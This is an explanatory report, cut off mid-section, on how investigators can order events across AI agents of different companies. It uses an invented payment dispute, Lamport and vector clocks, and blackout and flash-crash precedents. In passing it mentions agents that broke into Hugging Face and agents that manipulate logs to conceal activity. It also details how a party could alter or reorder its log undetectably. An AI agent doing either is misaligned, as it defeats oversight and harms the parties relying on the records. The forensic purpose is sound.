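# Reconstructing What Happened Across AI Agents Owned by Different Organizations

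## What investigators must establish when several companies' agents are involved

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service. Companies have begun to let such agents deal with outsiders, including other companies' agents. When these dealings lead to harm, an investigator must work out what happened from records the companies kept. No company has the whole record, and any company that holds part of it may be at fault.

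### Agents, operators and their records

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. One instruction from a person can therefore lead to dozens of actions that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents, concludes that a report on an agent has to describe a trajectory, meaning the reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses that led to the harm. For older AI systems, a single input and output might have been enough.

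The organization that runs an agent, its operator, chooses the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and normally keeps its records. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the default way to deploy a capable agent is to call a model on a vendor's servers, so even an agent with one operator leaves traces at two companies.

A company can become part of a multi-company agent system without deciding to build one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents for businesses. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries and found that few of them connected agents to one another on purpose. But consumers' agents had started to turn up as "users" of services built for people. In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform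 for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the intrusion.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log broadly, as any record that comes from using an AI system. Investigators of a cross-company incident will mostly want four kinds. The transcript contains the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it wrote down. The tool-call log lists the agent's requests to its tools, with their arguments and results. The counterparty's server logs record those requests as they arrived. Infrastructure providers, including the model's vendor and the cloud host, keep their own logs.

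The vendor and the company on the receiving end each see only part of what happened. As Chocron and colleagues describe it, the vendor can log the input, output, time, session and account of every model call, but it can't see the actions the agent then takes. The receiving company sees those actions and the network traffic, but can't tell which vendor account is behind them.

Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, give the everyday example of a firm's agent renewing a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a properly authenticated request, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the firm had put on the agent, or whether text the agent read along the way had changed its task. The firm can hand over a log that covers all this, but the provider would then be relying on a document controlled by the party whose account is in doubt.

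Even inside one company, "we log everything" can mean several things. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logs of a whole run, logs of single calls to a model or tool, and logs of messages between agents. A system can have one kind without the others. The survey also treats permissions separately, so a record of which agent acted does not count as a record of what that agent was allowed to do.

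### A payment that Birch tried to stop

In an invented example, three companies each have an agent. Alder's handles purchasing, Birch's handles sales, and Cedar's makes payments on Alder's instructions. Everything happens within fifteen seconds of 10:00:00, and every message takes one second to arrive. Each recorded step is called an event and is labeled with the company's initial and the step's place in that company's log.

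Alder sends Birch an order at second 0 (a1), and Birch receives it at second 1 (b1). Birch sends an invoice at second 5 (b2), which reaches Alder at 6 (a2). Alder sends Cedar a payment instruction at 8 (a3), and Cedar receives it at 9 (c1). At 10, Birch sends Cedar a hold to stop the payment (b3), as a seller might after noticing a wrong amount or account number. Cedar receives the hold at 11 (c2) but pays anyway at 12 (c3). At 13 Cedar sends Alder a confirmation (c4), which arrives at 14 (a4).

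Birch complains that Cedar paid after receiving the hold, and Cedar denies it. The true times given here show that Cedar received the hold one second before it paid, but an investigator does not have those times.

The answer also would not settle everything Birch and Cedar might argue about. In *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for recording what agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that current practice conflates three questions: what happened, what caused it, and who is accountable. They argue that each needs its own standard of evidence.

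What occurred is, in this dispute, a matter of order: did c2 come before c3?

Even if Cedar received the hold in time, it may have sat in a queue, unread by the model, while the agent finished a payment it had already begun. The hold would then have influenced nothing. The order of events can show that influence was possible, but not that it occurred. Influence is harder to establish in longer chains. Reid and colleagues point out that an investigator may lack part of the chain, or may have all of it and still be unable to identify the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions together.

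Whether Cedar should have stopped is a separate question. Cedar acts for Alder. Birch is only the party Alder is paying, and the contracts may give it no power to halt anything. Investigators cannot settle this question from a message log, however exact. Li and Xia state the general rule that a provenance record can describe a sequence of events without determining responsibility.

The same gap appears in what developers publish about their agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. These details help establish what an agent did, but knowing that an agent called a service does not show who authorized the call. Companies seem to lack the same information about their own agents. *Authorization Architectures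 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software and benefits from a low number, so the figure is best treated as rough.

Establishing the order of events may not settle who is responsible. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorizes a procurement agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake during a negotiation that lasts days, and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. Both companies' logs could agree on every step, and the companies could still dispute who bears the cost. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) includes a dispute of this type among its design cases. After one organization's agent delegates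 a task to the other's, the two organizations disagree about whether an action was authorized. The paper calls for a record of who asked whom that a neutral party can verify without trusting either operator.

### Four ways in which records mislead

Investigators must first establish the order of events, because claims about influence and responsibility depend on it. In the invented case, merging the three logs and sorting the entries by time gives a badly wrong order, even though nobody has lied.

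The cause is clock offset, the amount by which one clock is ahead of or behind another at a given moment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in its *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) that each machine typically stamps its log entries from its own internal clock, so a wrong clock produces wrong timestamps. Alder's clock is right, Birch's is 4 seconds fast, and Cedar's is 3 seconds slow. The sorted list below shows times in seconds after 10:00:00, with ties in arbitrary order.

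| Logged time | Event | True time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1: Alder sends the order | 0 |
| 5 | b1: Birch receives the order | 1 |
| 6 | a2: Alder receives the invoice | 6 |
| 6 | c1: Cedar receives the payment instruction | 9 |
| 8 | a3: Alder sends the payment instruction | 8 |
| 8 | c2: Cedar receives the hold | 11 |
| 9 | b2: Birch sends the invoice | 5 |
| 9 | c3: Cedar pays | 12 |
| 10 | c4: Cedar sends the confirmation | 13 |
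| 14 | a4: Alder receives the confirmation | 14 |
| 14 | b3: Birch sends the hold | 10 |

Three of the five messages seem to arrive before they were sent. By the recorded times, Alder receives the invoice three seconds before Birch sends it, Cedar receives the payment instruction two seconds before it was sent, and the hold arrives six seconds before it was sent. These impossible times are useful because they show that the clocks disagree.

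Cedar appears to pay at 9, and Birch appears to send the hold at 14, five seconds later. That order is possible, so the entry that matters most to the dispute doesn't look wrong. An investigator who compared only those two entries would clear Cedar, although Birch really sent the hold two seconds before the payment.

Finding the offset between clocks and subtracting it is sometimes easy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* describes an invented case in which it is harder, even though the offsets are constant. A responder lines up the logs of two web servers and a firewall from an event that lasted a few seconds. The responder spots a time-zone difference at once, but a small further shift does not correct the remaining differences.

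Investigators may, however, be able to settle the order from Cedar's log alone. It puts the hold at 8 and the payment at 9. Both timestamps come from the same clock, so a constant error in that clock can't reverse their order. If the log is genuine and complete, Birch is right and the other two logs aren't needed. Investigators therefore need to establish whether Cedar's log can be trusted.

That takes both integrity and completeness, which are easy to confuse. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were made, and it is complete if it contains everything it should. If Cedar left c2 out of its log at the time and nobody has touched the log since, the log has integrity but is useless on the one point in dispute. Li and Xia state that integrity does not establish completeness, and Sardianos and colleagues say that tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes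 detectable, proves "integrity, never completeness". Integrity does not establish truth either, since a false entry that Cedar wrote at the outset would also pass an integrity check. Reid and colleagues note that a company's signature under its own records shows that the company committed itself to their accuracy but does not prove that the actions happened.

A log loses its integrity when it is altered. After Birch complains, someone at Cedar changes the time of the hold in Cedar's log from 8 to 11, which puts it after the payment and the confirmation. If the log is an ordinary text file, the change takes a moment and leaves no mark in the file. The new entry still conflicts with Birch's log, which shows the hold leaving at 14, but an investigator who already knows that the clocks disagree will probably blame the clocks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents, too, may manipulate logs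 to conceal malicious activity if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so.

Selective logging means leaving some events out, whether by design, neglect or intent, and it is the usual reason a record is incomplete. Most of it is probably innocent. For example, Cedar's engineers might have set the system to record only the messages the agent acted on, so a hold the agent ignored would leave no entry. According to the guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, log sources often record only the details considered most important, so two logs of the same incident may have no value in common that could link them.

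The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and retention for at least six months, but according to Pustozerova and colleagues it prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Model providers may also keep records only briefly or not at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) concludes that "public defaults are not audit-ready". It also reports a method that can recover which agent produced each part of a joint output after the identity data is gone, but the method cannot recover who sent messages to whom, which is what Birch needs.

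Selective logging does the most damage in combination with clock offset. If c2 is missing from the table, the most obvious contradiction, a hold that arrives six seconds before it was sent, disappears, and the remaining entries seem to show that Cedar paid at 9 and Birch sent the hold at 14. Alder's entries still show that the clocks disagree, and a careful investigator could use them to establish that the hold was sent before the payment. But they couldn't establish whether it arrived in the two seconds between, so the investigator would have to rely on Cedar's word for that.

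Equivocation, the fourth way, means showing different versions of one record to different parties. Cedar could give Birch a log without the hold and give Alder, its customer, a log that includes it. Each version might be internally consistent and carry a valid signature, so the protocol that Li and Xia propose for evaluating evidence about agents tests for equivocation separately from tampering and omission. To find the discrepancy, Birch and Alder would have to compare their copies, and whether they can depends partly on who has a legal right to see what.

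## Ordering events without a shared clock, from 1978

The clocks at Alder, Birch and Cedar disagree, but an investigator can recover much of the order of events without them, because nobody can receive a message before it is sent. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) bases its definition of order on this fact. It deals with programs on separate computers that have to agree on which goes first, for example when two of them need the same resource. Its methods carry over fairly well to agents run by different companies, except that these agents may have a motive to lie to each other, unlike programs written by one team.

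### Happened-before

Lamport describes a system as a set of processes that exchange messages. The events of one process form a sequence, so their order is never in doubt. In the example, each company's agent is one process. An event x happened before an event y in any of three cases:

1. Both events belong to the same participant, and x comes earlier in its sequence.
2. x is the sending of a message, and y is the receipt of that message.
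3. Some event z lies between them, so that x happened before z and z happened before y.

Nothing else counts. If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent.

Birch sent the hold (b3) before Cedar received it (c2), by the second case. Cedar received it before the payment (c3), by the first case, because Cedar's own log lists the two events in that order. So, by the third case, Birch sent the hold before the payment. This argument uses none of the timestamps that made the sorted list in the previous section misleading.

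Alder's payment instruction (a3) and Birch's hold (b3) are concurrent because no chain of messages leads from either to the other, even though they are two seconds apart in true time. Going by the messages, Alder could not have known about the hold when it told Cedar to pay, so nobody can accuse it of ignoring the hold. Nor could Birch have been reacting to the payment instruction.

Lamport defined "before" without mentioning time because a system's behavior has to be judged by events observable inside it, and even real clocks inside it are never perfectly accurate. He compared the definition to special relativity, in which two events have a fixed order only if a signal could have traveled from one to the other. His definition is narrower because it considers only messages that were actually sent.

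According to a footnote in the same paper, the receipt of a message might mean that a bit was set in the computer or that a subprogram ran to handle the message, and these can happen in different orders. This distinction matters more for agents than it probably did in 1978. Cedar's c2 is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mark either the hold's arrival in a queue or its entry into the model's input. An investigator has to find out which of these Cedar's software records before drawing conclusions from the order of events.

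### One counter per participant

An investigator who has all three logs and can match every receipt to its sending can work out the happened-before relation by following the chains, without any special labels. Labels help when a log is missing or the messages are hard to match, because they carry some of the history with the messages.

Lamport's label is a single number. Each participant keeps a counter, adds one before each of its events, and writes the current value on every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter higher than both its own previous value and the value on the message. In the example, counters start at zero and the receiver uses the smallest number that is high enough.

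Alder's counter is 1 after it sends the order. The invoice arrives with the number 3, so Alder's counter jumps to 4. Later, the hold reaches Cedar with the number 4. Cedar's counter is already at 6, which is larger, so Cedar numbers the hold's arrival 7.

The table gives these counters for all eleven events, in true order. The last column is explained below.

| Event | True time | Counter | Vector (Alder, Birch, Cedar) |
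|---|---|---|---|
| a1: Alder sends the order | 0 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| b1: Birch receives the order | 1 | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| b2: Birch sends the invoice | 5 | 3 | (1,2,0) |
| a2: Alder receives the invoice | 6 | 4 | (2,2,0) |
| a3: Alder sends the payment instruction | 8 | 5 | (3,2,0) |
| c1: Cedar receives the payment instruction | 9 | 6 | (3,2,1) |
| b3: Birch sends the hold | 10 | 4 | (1,3,0) |
| c2: Cedar receives the hold | 11 | 7 | (3,3,2) |
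| c3: Cedar pays | 12 | 8 | (3,3,3) |
| c4: Cedar sends the confirmation | 13 | 9 | (3,3,4) |
| a4: Alder receives the confirmation | 14 | 10 | (4,3,4) |

If x happened before y, then x has the lower counter, but x can also have the lower counter when it didn't happen before y. The hold (b3) has a 4 and the payment instruction (a3) has a 5, although the two are concurrent and the instruction went out first. Someone who sorted the events by counter would conclude that Birch tried to stop the payment before Alder had ordered it.

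Lamport used the counters to put all events in a single order, breaking ties by an arbitrary ranking of the participants, and called the result "somewhat arbitrary". This was enough for his purpose, because programs waiting for a shared resource only need to agree on an order that respects happened-before. An investigator wants to know what took place, and can safely use the counters only to rule out that one event happened before another. For example, a3 has a higher counter than b3, so a3 did not happen before b3, but b3 may or may not have happened before a3.

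### Vector clocks

A single number cannot distinguish an earlier event from an unrelated one. Fidge (1988), in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, objected that such numbers preserve only one of many equally valid orderings. He replaced the number with a list, now called a vector clock, that has one entry for each participant. Friedemann Mattern independently arrived at the same idea that year.

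In the form used here, all entries start at zero. A participant adds one to its own entry for each of its events and sends the whole list with every message. When it receives a message, it keeps the larger value in each position from the incoming list and its own, then adds one to its own entry for the receipt.

When the hold reaches Cedar, Cedar's vector is (3,2,1) and the hold carries (1,3,0). Taking the larger value in each position gives (3,3,1), and counting the receipt, c2, makes it (3,3,2). The entries count events at Alder, Birch and Cedar in that order, so three events at Alder and three at Birch happened before c2, the second event at Cedar.

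Comparing the vectors of two different events, x and y, position by position shows whether one happened before the other. If no entry in x's vector is larger than the matching entry in y's, x happened before y. If each vector has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, the events are concurrent. The payment instruction has the vector (3,2,0) and the hold has (1,3,0). The instruction has the larger entry in Alder's position and the hold has the larger entry in Birch's, so they are concurrent, which the counters 5 and 4 could not show.

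No entry in the hold's vector, (1,3,0), is larger than the matching entry in the payment's, (3,3,3), so the hold happened before the payment. Birch's entry alone is enough to show this. The hold is Birch's third event, and the payment's vector has a 3 in Birch's position, so the payment's history must include the hold.

Software may use a different version of the rule. Fidge's original also raises the sender's entry to one more than the value received, to allow for transit time, and he adjusts his comparison to match. Under that rule, Cedar's receipt of the hold would have a 4 in Birch's position. An investigator who assumed the simpler rule would look for a fourth event at Birch that never occurred.

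This does not depend entirely on Cedar's log, because Alder's log has a copy of the confirmation Cedar sent, with the vector (3,3,4). If Cedar later deleted its record of receiving the hold and renumbered the remaining events, its log would give the confirmation as (3,2,3), which would contradict Alder's copy.

But suppose Cedar keeps the receipt in its log and swaps its order with the payment. The payment becomes (3,2,2), the receipt becomes (3,3,3), and the confirmation is still (3,3,4). Nothing at Alder or Birch conflicts with the altered log. The vectors prove that Cedar had the hold before it paid only if Cedar's log correctly records the order of two events inside Cedar, with no message sent between them.

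### Logs that stop at different places

Logs collected from several companies may not all end at the same moment, and some may have gaps. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, dealt with the closely related problem of recording the state of a whole system while it runs, when its parts share no clock. They compared it to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, several photographers can't take their pictures at exactly the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the combined picture should still make sense.

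In their example of a picture that doesn't make sense, two processes pass a single token back and forth. One process records its state while it has the token, then sends the token. The state of the communication channel is recorded while the token is in transit. The combined records show two tokens, although the system only ever has one.

Chandy and Lamport prevent this with a message called a marker. After a process records its state, it sends a marker on each outgoing channel before sending anything else there. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so at once, before processing later messages from that channel. If messages arrive on a channel after a process has recorded its state but before the marker arrives on that channel, the process records them as in transit.

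The system could provably have passed through the recorded state on its way from its actual state when the recording began to its actual state when the recording ended. It may never have been in the recorded state, but this weaker guarantee is still enough for many purposes.

Investigators normally arrive too late to send markers, but they can use the underlying condition that the messages received on a channel can't outnumber those sent on it. A cut is a set of logs, each taken up to some point. It is consistent if, for every message received in the cut, the sending is also in the cut.

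A cut that includes Alder's log up to the arrival of the invoice (a2) and Birch's log up to the arrival of the order (b1) shows the invoice being received but not sent. An investigator can tell from this, without knowing anything about the clocks, that either Birch's log stops too early or an entry is missing.

However, the test can expose a sender that hides a message, but not a recipient that does. A sending without a receipt is consistent, because the message might still be on its way. If Birch's log contains the hold and Cedar's log lacks its receipt, the cut passes. Chandy and Lamport assume that every message arrives after a finite delay but set no limit on its length, so waiting longer never turns the missing receipt into a contradiction. Cedar, the party with something to hide here, is the recipient, so the test would not expose it if it left the receipt out of its log.

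A channel that delivers messages in the order sent, which Chandy and Lamport also assume, offers a partial way around this. If Birch had sent Cedar a second message after the hold, Cedar's log of that message would have shown that the hold had arrived too. This doesn't help in the example, because Birch sent nothing after the hold.

Lamport points out that without physical time, no one can tell a failed process from one that is only pausing between events. An agent that never answered a hold might have crashed or been about to answer, and the order of messages would be the same in either case.

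Vectors make the cut test stronger because a gap can show up in the log of a company that neither sent nor received the missing message. Suppose Birch loses an entry, so its log ends with its second event, the invoice (b2). Alder never received the hold, but the confirmation it got from Cedar has a 3 in Birch's position. Alder's log alone is enough to show that Birch's is incomplete, though not what the missing event was.

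### Influence that did not happen, and influence outside the messages

Lamport notes that, under his definition, saying x happened before y also means that x could have affected y. *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) uses "false causality" for messages that are linked in this sense but have nothing to do with each other. For example, a process may receive one message and then send another because an internal timer went off.

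The happened-before relation becomes less useful for narrowing down causes as agents exchange more messages. After a few rounds of messages among a group of agents, almost every early event happened before almost every later one, so an investigator looking for the cause of a bad payment is left with most of the log. It is often more useful to find that x did not happen before y, because then x did not affect y through any message that the logs cover.

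Lamport's ordering can contradict the real order of events when people communicate outside the system. In his example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The second request can easily get the lower number, because the phone call is not a message in the system. Lamport called this "anomalous behavior" and showed that no method based only on events inside the system can rule it out.

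Cheriton and Skeen argue that such hidden channels are normal. In their main example, two copies of a factory control program share a database. One copy gets an instruction to start processing a batch, and shortly afterwards the other gets an instruction to stop. The database handles the requests in the right order. Each copy then announces its result over the network, but another machine may receive "stop" before "start" because the order was fixed in the database and the network has no record of it.

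The channel can also be something in the physical world. In another of their examples, one program reports a fire, a second reports that it is out, and the first then reports that the fire has started again. Only the fire itself connects these reports, not any message, so a third program gets the "fire out" message last and wrongly concludes that all is well.

Agents have many channels like these. Two companies' agents may read and edit the same document, or read the same web page. A person at Birch may phone a person at Alder. If Birch had posted a warning on a shared supplier portal and Alder's agent had read it before sending the payment instruction, the vectors in the table would be the same. Events a3 and b3 would still come out as concurrent, but the earlier conclusion that Alder could not have known about the hold would be wrong.

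Lamport offers two solutions. People can pass the ordering information through the outside channel, so that the caller tells the friend the number of the first request and the friend asks for a higher one. Or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough, which the next section covers. Cheriton and Skeen prefer to store the ordering in the shared data. If each record in the factory's database had a version number, any recipient could sort the announcements correctly. This is probably the most practical of the three for investigators, because a portal or code repository that numbers its versions and logs who read each one lets them see a channel that would otherwise be hidden.

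Their paper started a dispute by criticizing communication software that delivers all messages in an order consistent with happened-before. They argued that the application should handle ordering instead. Birman, who had developed such a system, Isis, called their discussion "distorted and incomplete" in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen’s Criticism* and thought it unfair to Isis. A reading-group note from MIT CSAIL (2013) says that the design principle behind their argument, which keeps application-specific functions out of the network, is frequently misapplied. An investigator doesn't have to take a side, because whichever software handles the ordering, hidden channels limit what anyone can infer from it, as Lamport had pointed out fifteen years before their paper.

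### Many agents, some of them short-lived

A vector needs one entry per participant. The added size is negligible with three companies, but with 1,200 agents and 8 bytes per entry, every message carries an extra 9.6 kB, which may well be more than the message itself.

Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that no shorter list of numbers, compared position by position, can distinguish ordered events from concurrent ones in every case. One way to see why is to put the agents in a ring. Each agent sends a note to every other agent except its right neighbor, and only then reads the notes it has received. Each agent gets no note from its left neighbor, so its reading and that neighbor's sending form a concurrent pair.

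To show that a pair is concurrent, some position in the list must have a larger number at the sending than at the reading. If one position did this for two agents, P and Q, its number at the sending by P's left neighbor would be larger than its number at P's reading. P's reading came after the sending by Q's left neighbor, so the number at P's reading is at least as large as the number at that sending, which would be larger than the number at Q's reading. Q's reading came after the sending by P's left neighbor, so the number at Q's reading is at least as large as the number at that sending. The number at the sending by P's left neighbor would then be larger than itself, which is impossible, so each agent needs its own position.

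Lamport's definition requires the events of a participant to form a single sequence, so each agent needs its own entry in the vector, even though one entry per company would save space. If Cedar ran fifty agents side by side and numbered their events in one series, every event at Cedar would appear to have happened before every later one, and the vectors would show possible influence even between agents that never communicated.

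An agent may also start several sub-agents for parts of a task, each lasting only a few minutes. Lamport says in passing that extending his definition to a process that splits would be trivial. Fidge allows for processes created during a run by letting the list grow. A participant adds a position when it first receives information, directly or indirectly, from a new process, and treats any missing position as zero. This works if every process has a unique name. But positions are never removed, so a thousand sub-agents that finished last week still take up a thousand positions.

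Interval tree clocks, which Almeida, Baquero and Fonte introduced in 2008, let the list shrink again. Each agent owns a part of the line from 0 to 1 instead of a numbered position. The agent's history is a set of heights above that line, and it records an event by raising the height somewhere over the part it owns. One event happened before another if its heights are lower at some points and higher at none.

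Say an agent owns the whole line, at height 0, and starts a sub-agent. It keeps the left half and gives the sub-agent the right half, without asking a central registry for a new name. The agent then records one event and the sub-agent two, so the agent has heights 1 and 0, and the sub-agent has 0 and 2. Each is higher on its own half, so their latest events correctly count as concurrent. When the sub-agent finishes, it returns its half, and the agent takes the greater height at each point, giving 1 and 2. For its next event, the agent can raise the left half to 2, which makes the line level, so one number describes it.

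The saving depends on sub-agents returning their parts of the line. If one crashes, its part is left without an owner. Charron-Bost's result also still applies, so 1,200 agents that are all active at once can still need about 1,200 numbers. The stamp gives investigators the order of events but not the agent behind each one, because the same part of the line may belong to different agents at different times. The log has to record each event's agent separately.

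All of these methods rely on every participant labeling its messages honestly from the start. Cedar's software could receive the hold and not merge its vector. The payment would then go into the log as (3,2,2), and the confirmation would reach Alder as (3,2,3). No comparison would reveal an inconsistency, and the hold would look like a message still on its way.

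## When clocks disagree: lessons from power and market failures, 2003 to today

Vector clocks help only if the software was attaching them to messages before anything went wrong. Most logs have ordinary timestamps, so investigators have to work with clocks that disagree. Investigators faced this problem after a blackout in 2003 and a stock-market crash in 2010, each of which spread across many organizations within minutes. Both events led regulators to demand better records and more accurate clocks.

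### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the US and Canada without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) counts more than 800 events, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down, most of them between 16:06 and 16:12. The investigators needed the order of these events before they could analyze anything else. Most of the records had timestamps, but the recorders belonged to many companies and were not all synchronized to the same standard clock.

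According to ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*, some events that happened at the same moment had timestamps as much as seven minutes apart. That is longer than the main part of the cascade, so sorting by timestamp could have put one of the last failures before the first. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems attributed the mismatch to some clocks not following the national time standard and some recording computers developing a backlog. A backlog is probably harder to correct because the delay it causes varies, so subtracting a fixed amount from every timestamp would not remove it.

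The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating standards, did much of the technical work. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) describes how separate teams each built a sequence of events for one area and used a database to help reconcile conflicting timestamps. NERC called the task "painstakingly arduous". It published a first sequence on September 12, four weeks after the blackout.

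The offset between two clocks is easier to measure on the grid than in a network of agents. When a line between two companies fails, recorders at both ends register the failure almost at once, so the difference between their timestamps is the offset between their clocks. Two agents rarely record the same moment. One records sending a message and the other records receiving it, so the difference between their timestamps also includes the unknown time the message took to arrive.

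The task force warned that its timeline was not meant to show what caused what or who was at fault. It recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronized recorders at every type of facility whose data a future investigation might need. The recorders should also timestamp data at the point of observation, to address timing errors caused by backlogs as well as by wrong clocks.

The grid standard, reproduced in the Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), a filing with Quebec's energy regulator, now requires clocks to be within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Owners must keep the data retrievable for 10 days and supply it within 30 days of a request. Ten days is enough only if someone asks for the data quickly. Three days after the 2003 blackout, NERC told grid operators to preserve their data.

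A separate standard, NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, covers solar, wind and similar plants. It allows an error of 1 millisecond for most devices but 100 milliseconds for individual inverter units. It took effect on April 1, 2025, and Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals* describes a phased timetable for compliance.

How accurate a clock needs to be depends on its use. *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements* (Dagle, 2021) lists 1 second for control-room data, 1 millisecond for recording events, and 1 microsecond for comparing the phase of the current at distant points. An agent's steps usually include a call to a language model, which often takes a second or more, so even the 100 milliseconds allowed for inverters would often be good enough to order them. It may not be enough to order the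 ordinary software calls between those steps, which can be much faster.

### The 2010 crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings on September 30, nearly five months later. They concluded that a large automated sale of stock-index futures, made when traders were already nervous, had set off selling that spread to shares on many trading venues.

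No single record showed orders across all these venues. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources. The system the SEC used to request data from brokers covered executed trades, but not orders, changes or cancellations. Individual markets had their own audit trails, often in different formats and sometimes with no common field for matching records. Combining them was slow and prone to error.

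Timestamps could also mislead as those from the backlogged computers had in 2003. The data firm Nanex reported in 2010 that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had waited in a queue and received their timestamps only as they left it. Old prices therefore looked current, and synchronizing the clocks would not have fixed this.

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule in 2012. It approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, and in July 2024 the exchanges reported that the system was complete. Exchanges and brokers report to a central database whenever they receive, route, modify, cancel or execute an order. The database links these reports through a chain of order identifiers, so it can follow an order from one firm to the next without relying on clocks. Timestamps are still needed to compare the timing of unlinked orders.

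The table compares the largest clock errors allowed under the US plan and the EU's trading rules. The US measures error against the clock of its National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the EU against UTC.

| Type of system | US audit trail | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 microseconds | 100 microseconds, or 1 millisecond for slower venues |
| Firms using high-frequency trading | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
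| Other automated trading by firms | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Manual or voice trading | 1 second | 1 second |

Two US brokers could both comply with clock synchronization rules and still have clocks 100 milliseconds apart, a long time in electronic trading. Two compliant high-frequency firms in the EU could differ by no more than 200 microseconds. A 2024 revision of EU law extended the duty to synchronize clocks beyond trading venues and their members, for example to firms that publish trade data. Detailed rules adopted in 2025 replaced those of 2017.

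The audit trail has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million. The exchanges first approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025, and their budget for 2026 is about $156 million. Costs are higher partly because the plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

Opponents also objected to a database that could link every trade to the investor's name. The SEC has since let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal data. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. Litigants have challenged the SEC's authority to require the system at all, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the order that set how the industry would pay for it.

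By late 2026 the system was still running, but its future was uncertain. The SEC had opened a full review in April. According to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the review covers whether to replace the audit trail or have the SEC run it directly. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, favors direct control and blames the present governance for cost overruns (*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*). SEC chairman Atkins (2026) pointed to the savings already made and called for fundamental changes (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). A central repository for agents' records would probably meet similar objections.

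Despite its cost, the audit trail would cover only part of a second flash crash. It includes shares and options but not futures, and regulators blamed the 2010 crash on a sale of futures.

### Why clocks err, and how computers correct them

Computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. A crystal that runs fast by 20 parts per million, an ordinary error, gains about 1.7 seconds a day. The rate also changes with temperature. An uncorrected clock therefore drifts, slowly changing its offset from other clocks.

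Agents often run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware with others. If the host pauses a virtual machine, the clock inside it may stop too, and stay behind by the length of the pause until something corrects it. The correction can leave a jump in the log's timestamps. A correction that moves the clock backwards can give a later event an earlier timestamp, even on a single machine.

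Leap seconds cause a rarer problem. Timekeepers have occasionally added a second to UTC to keep it in line with the Earth's rotation. Some systems repeat a second when this happens, while others, including Google's, spread the extra second over a whole day. During that day, the clocks of two companies that each handle the change correctly can differ by up to half a second. The latest leap second came at the end of 2016, and an international conference decided in 2022 to effectively end the practice by 2035.

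Most computers correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which David Mills developed in the 1980s. A computer asks a time server for the time, and the exchange produces four timestamps. The computer uses its own clock to record when it sends the request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4), and the server uses its clock to record when it receives the request (T2) and when it replies (T3).

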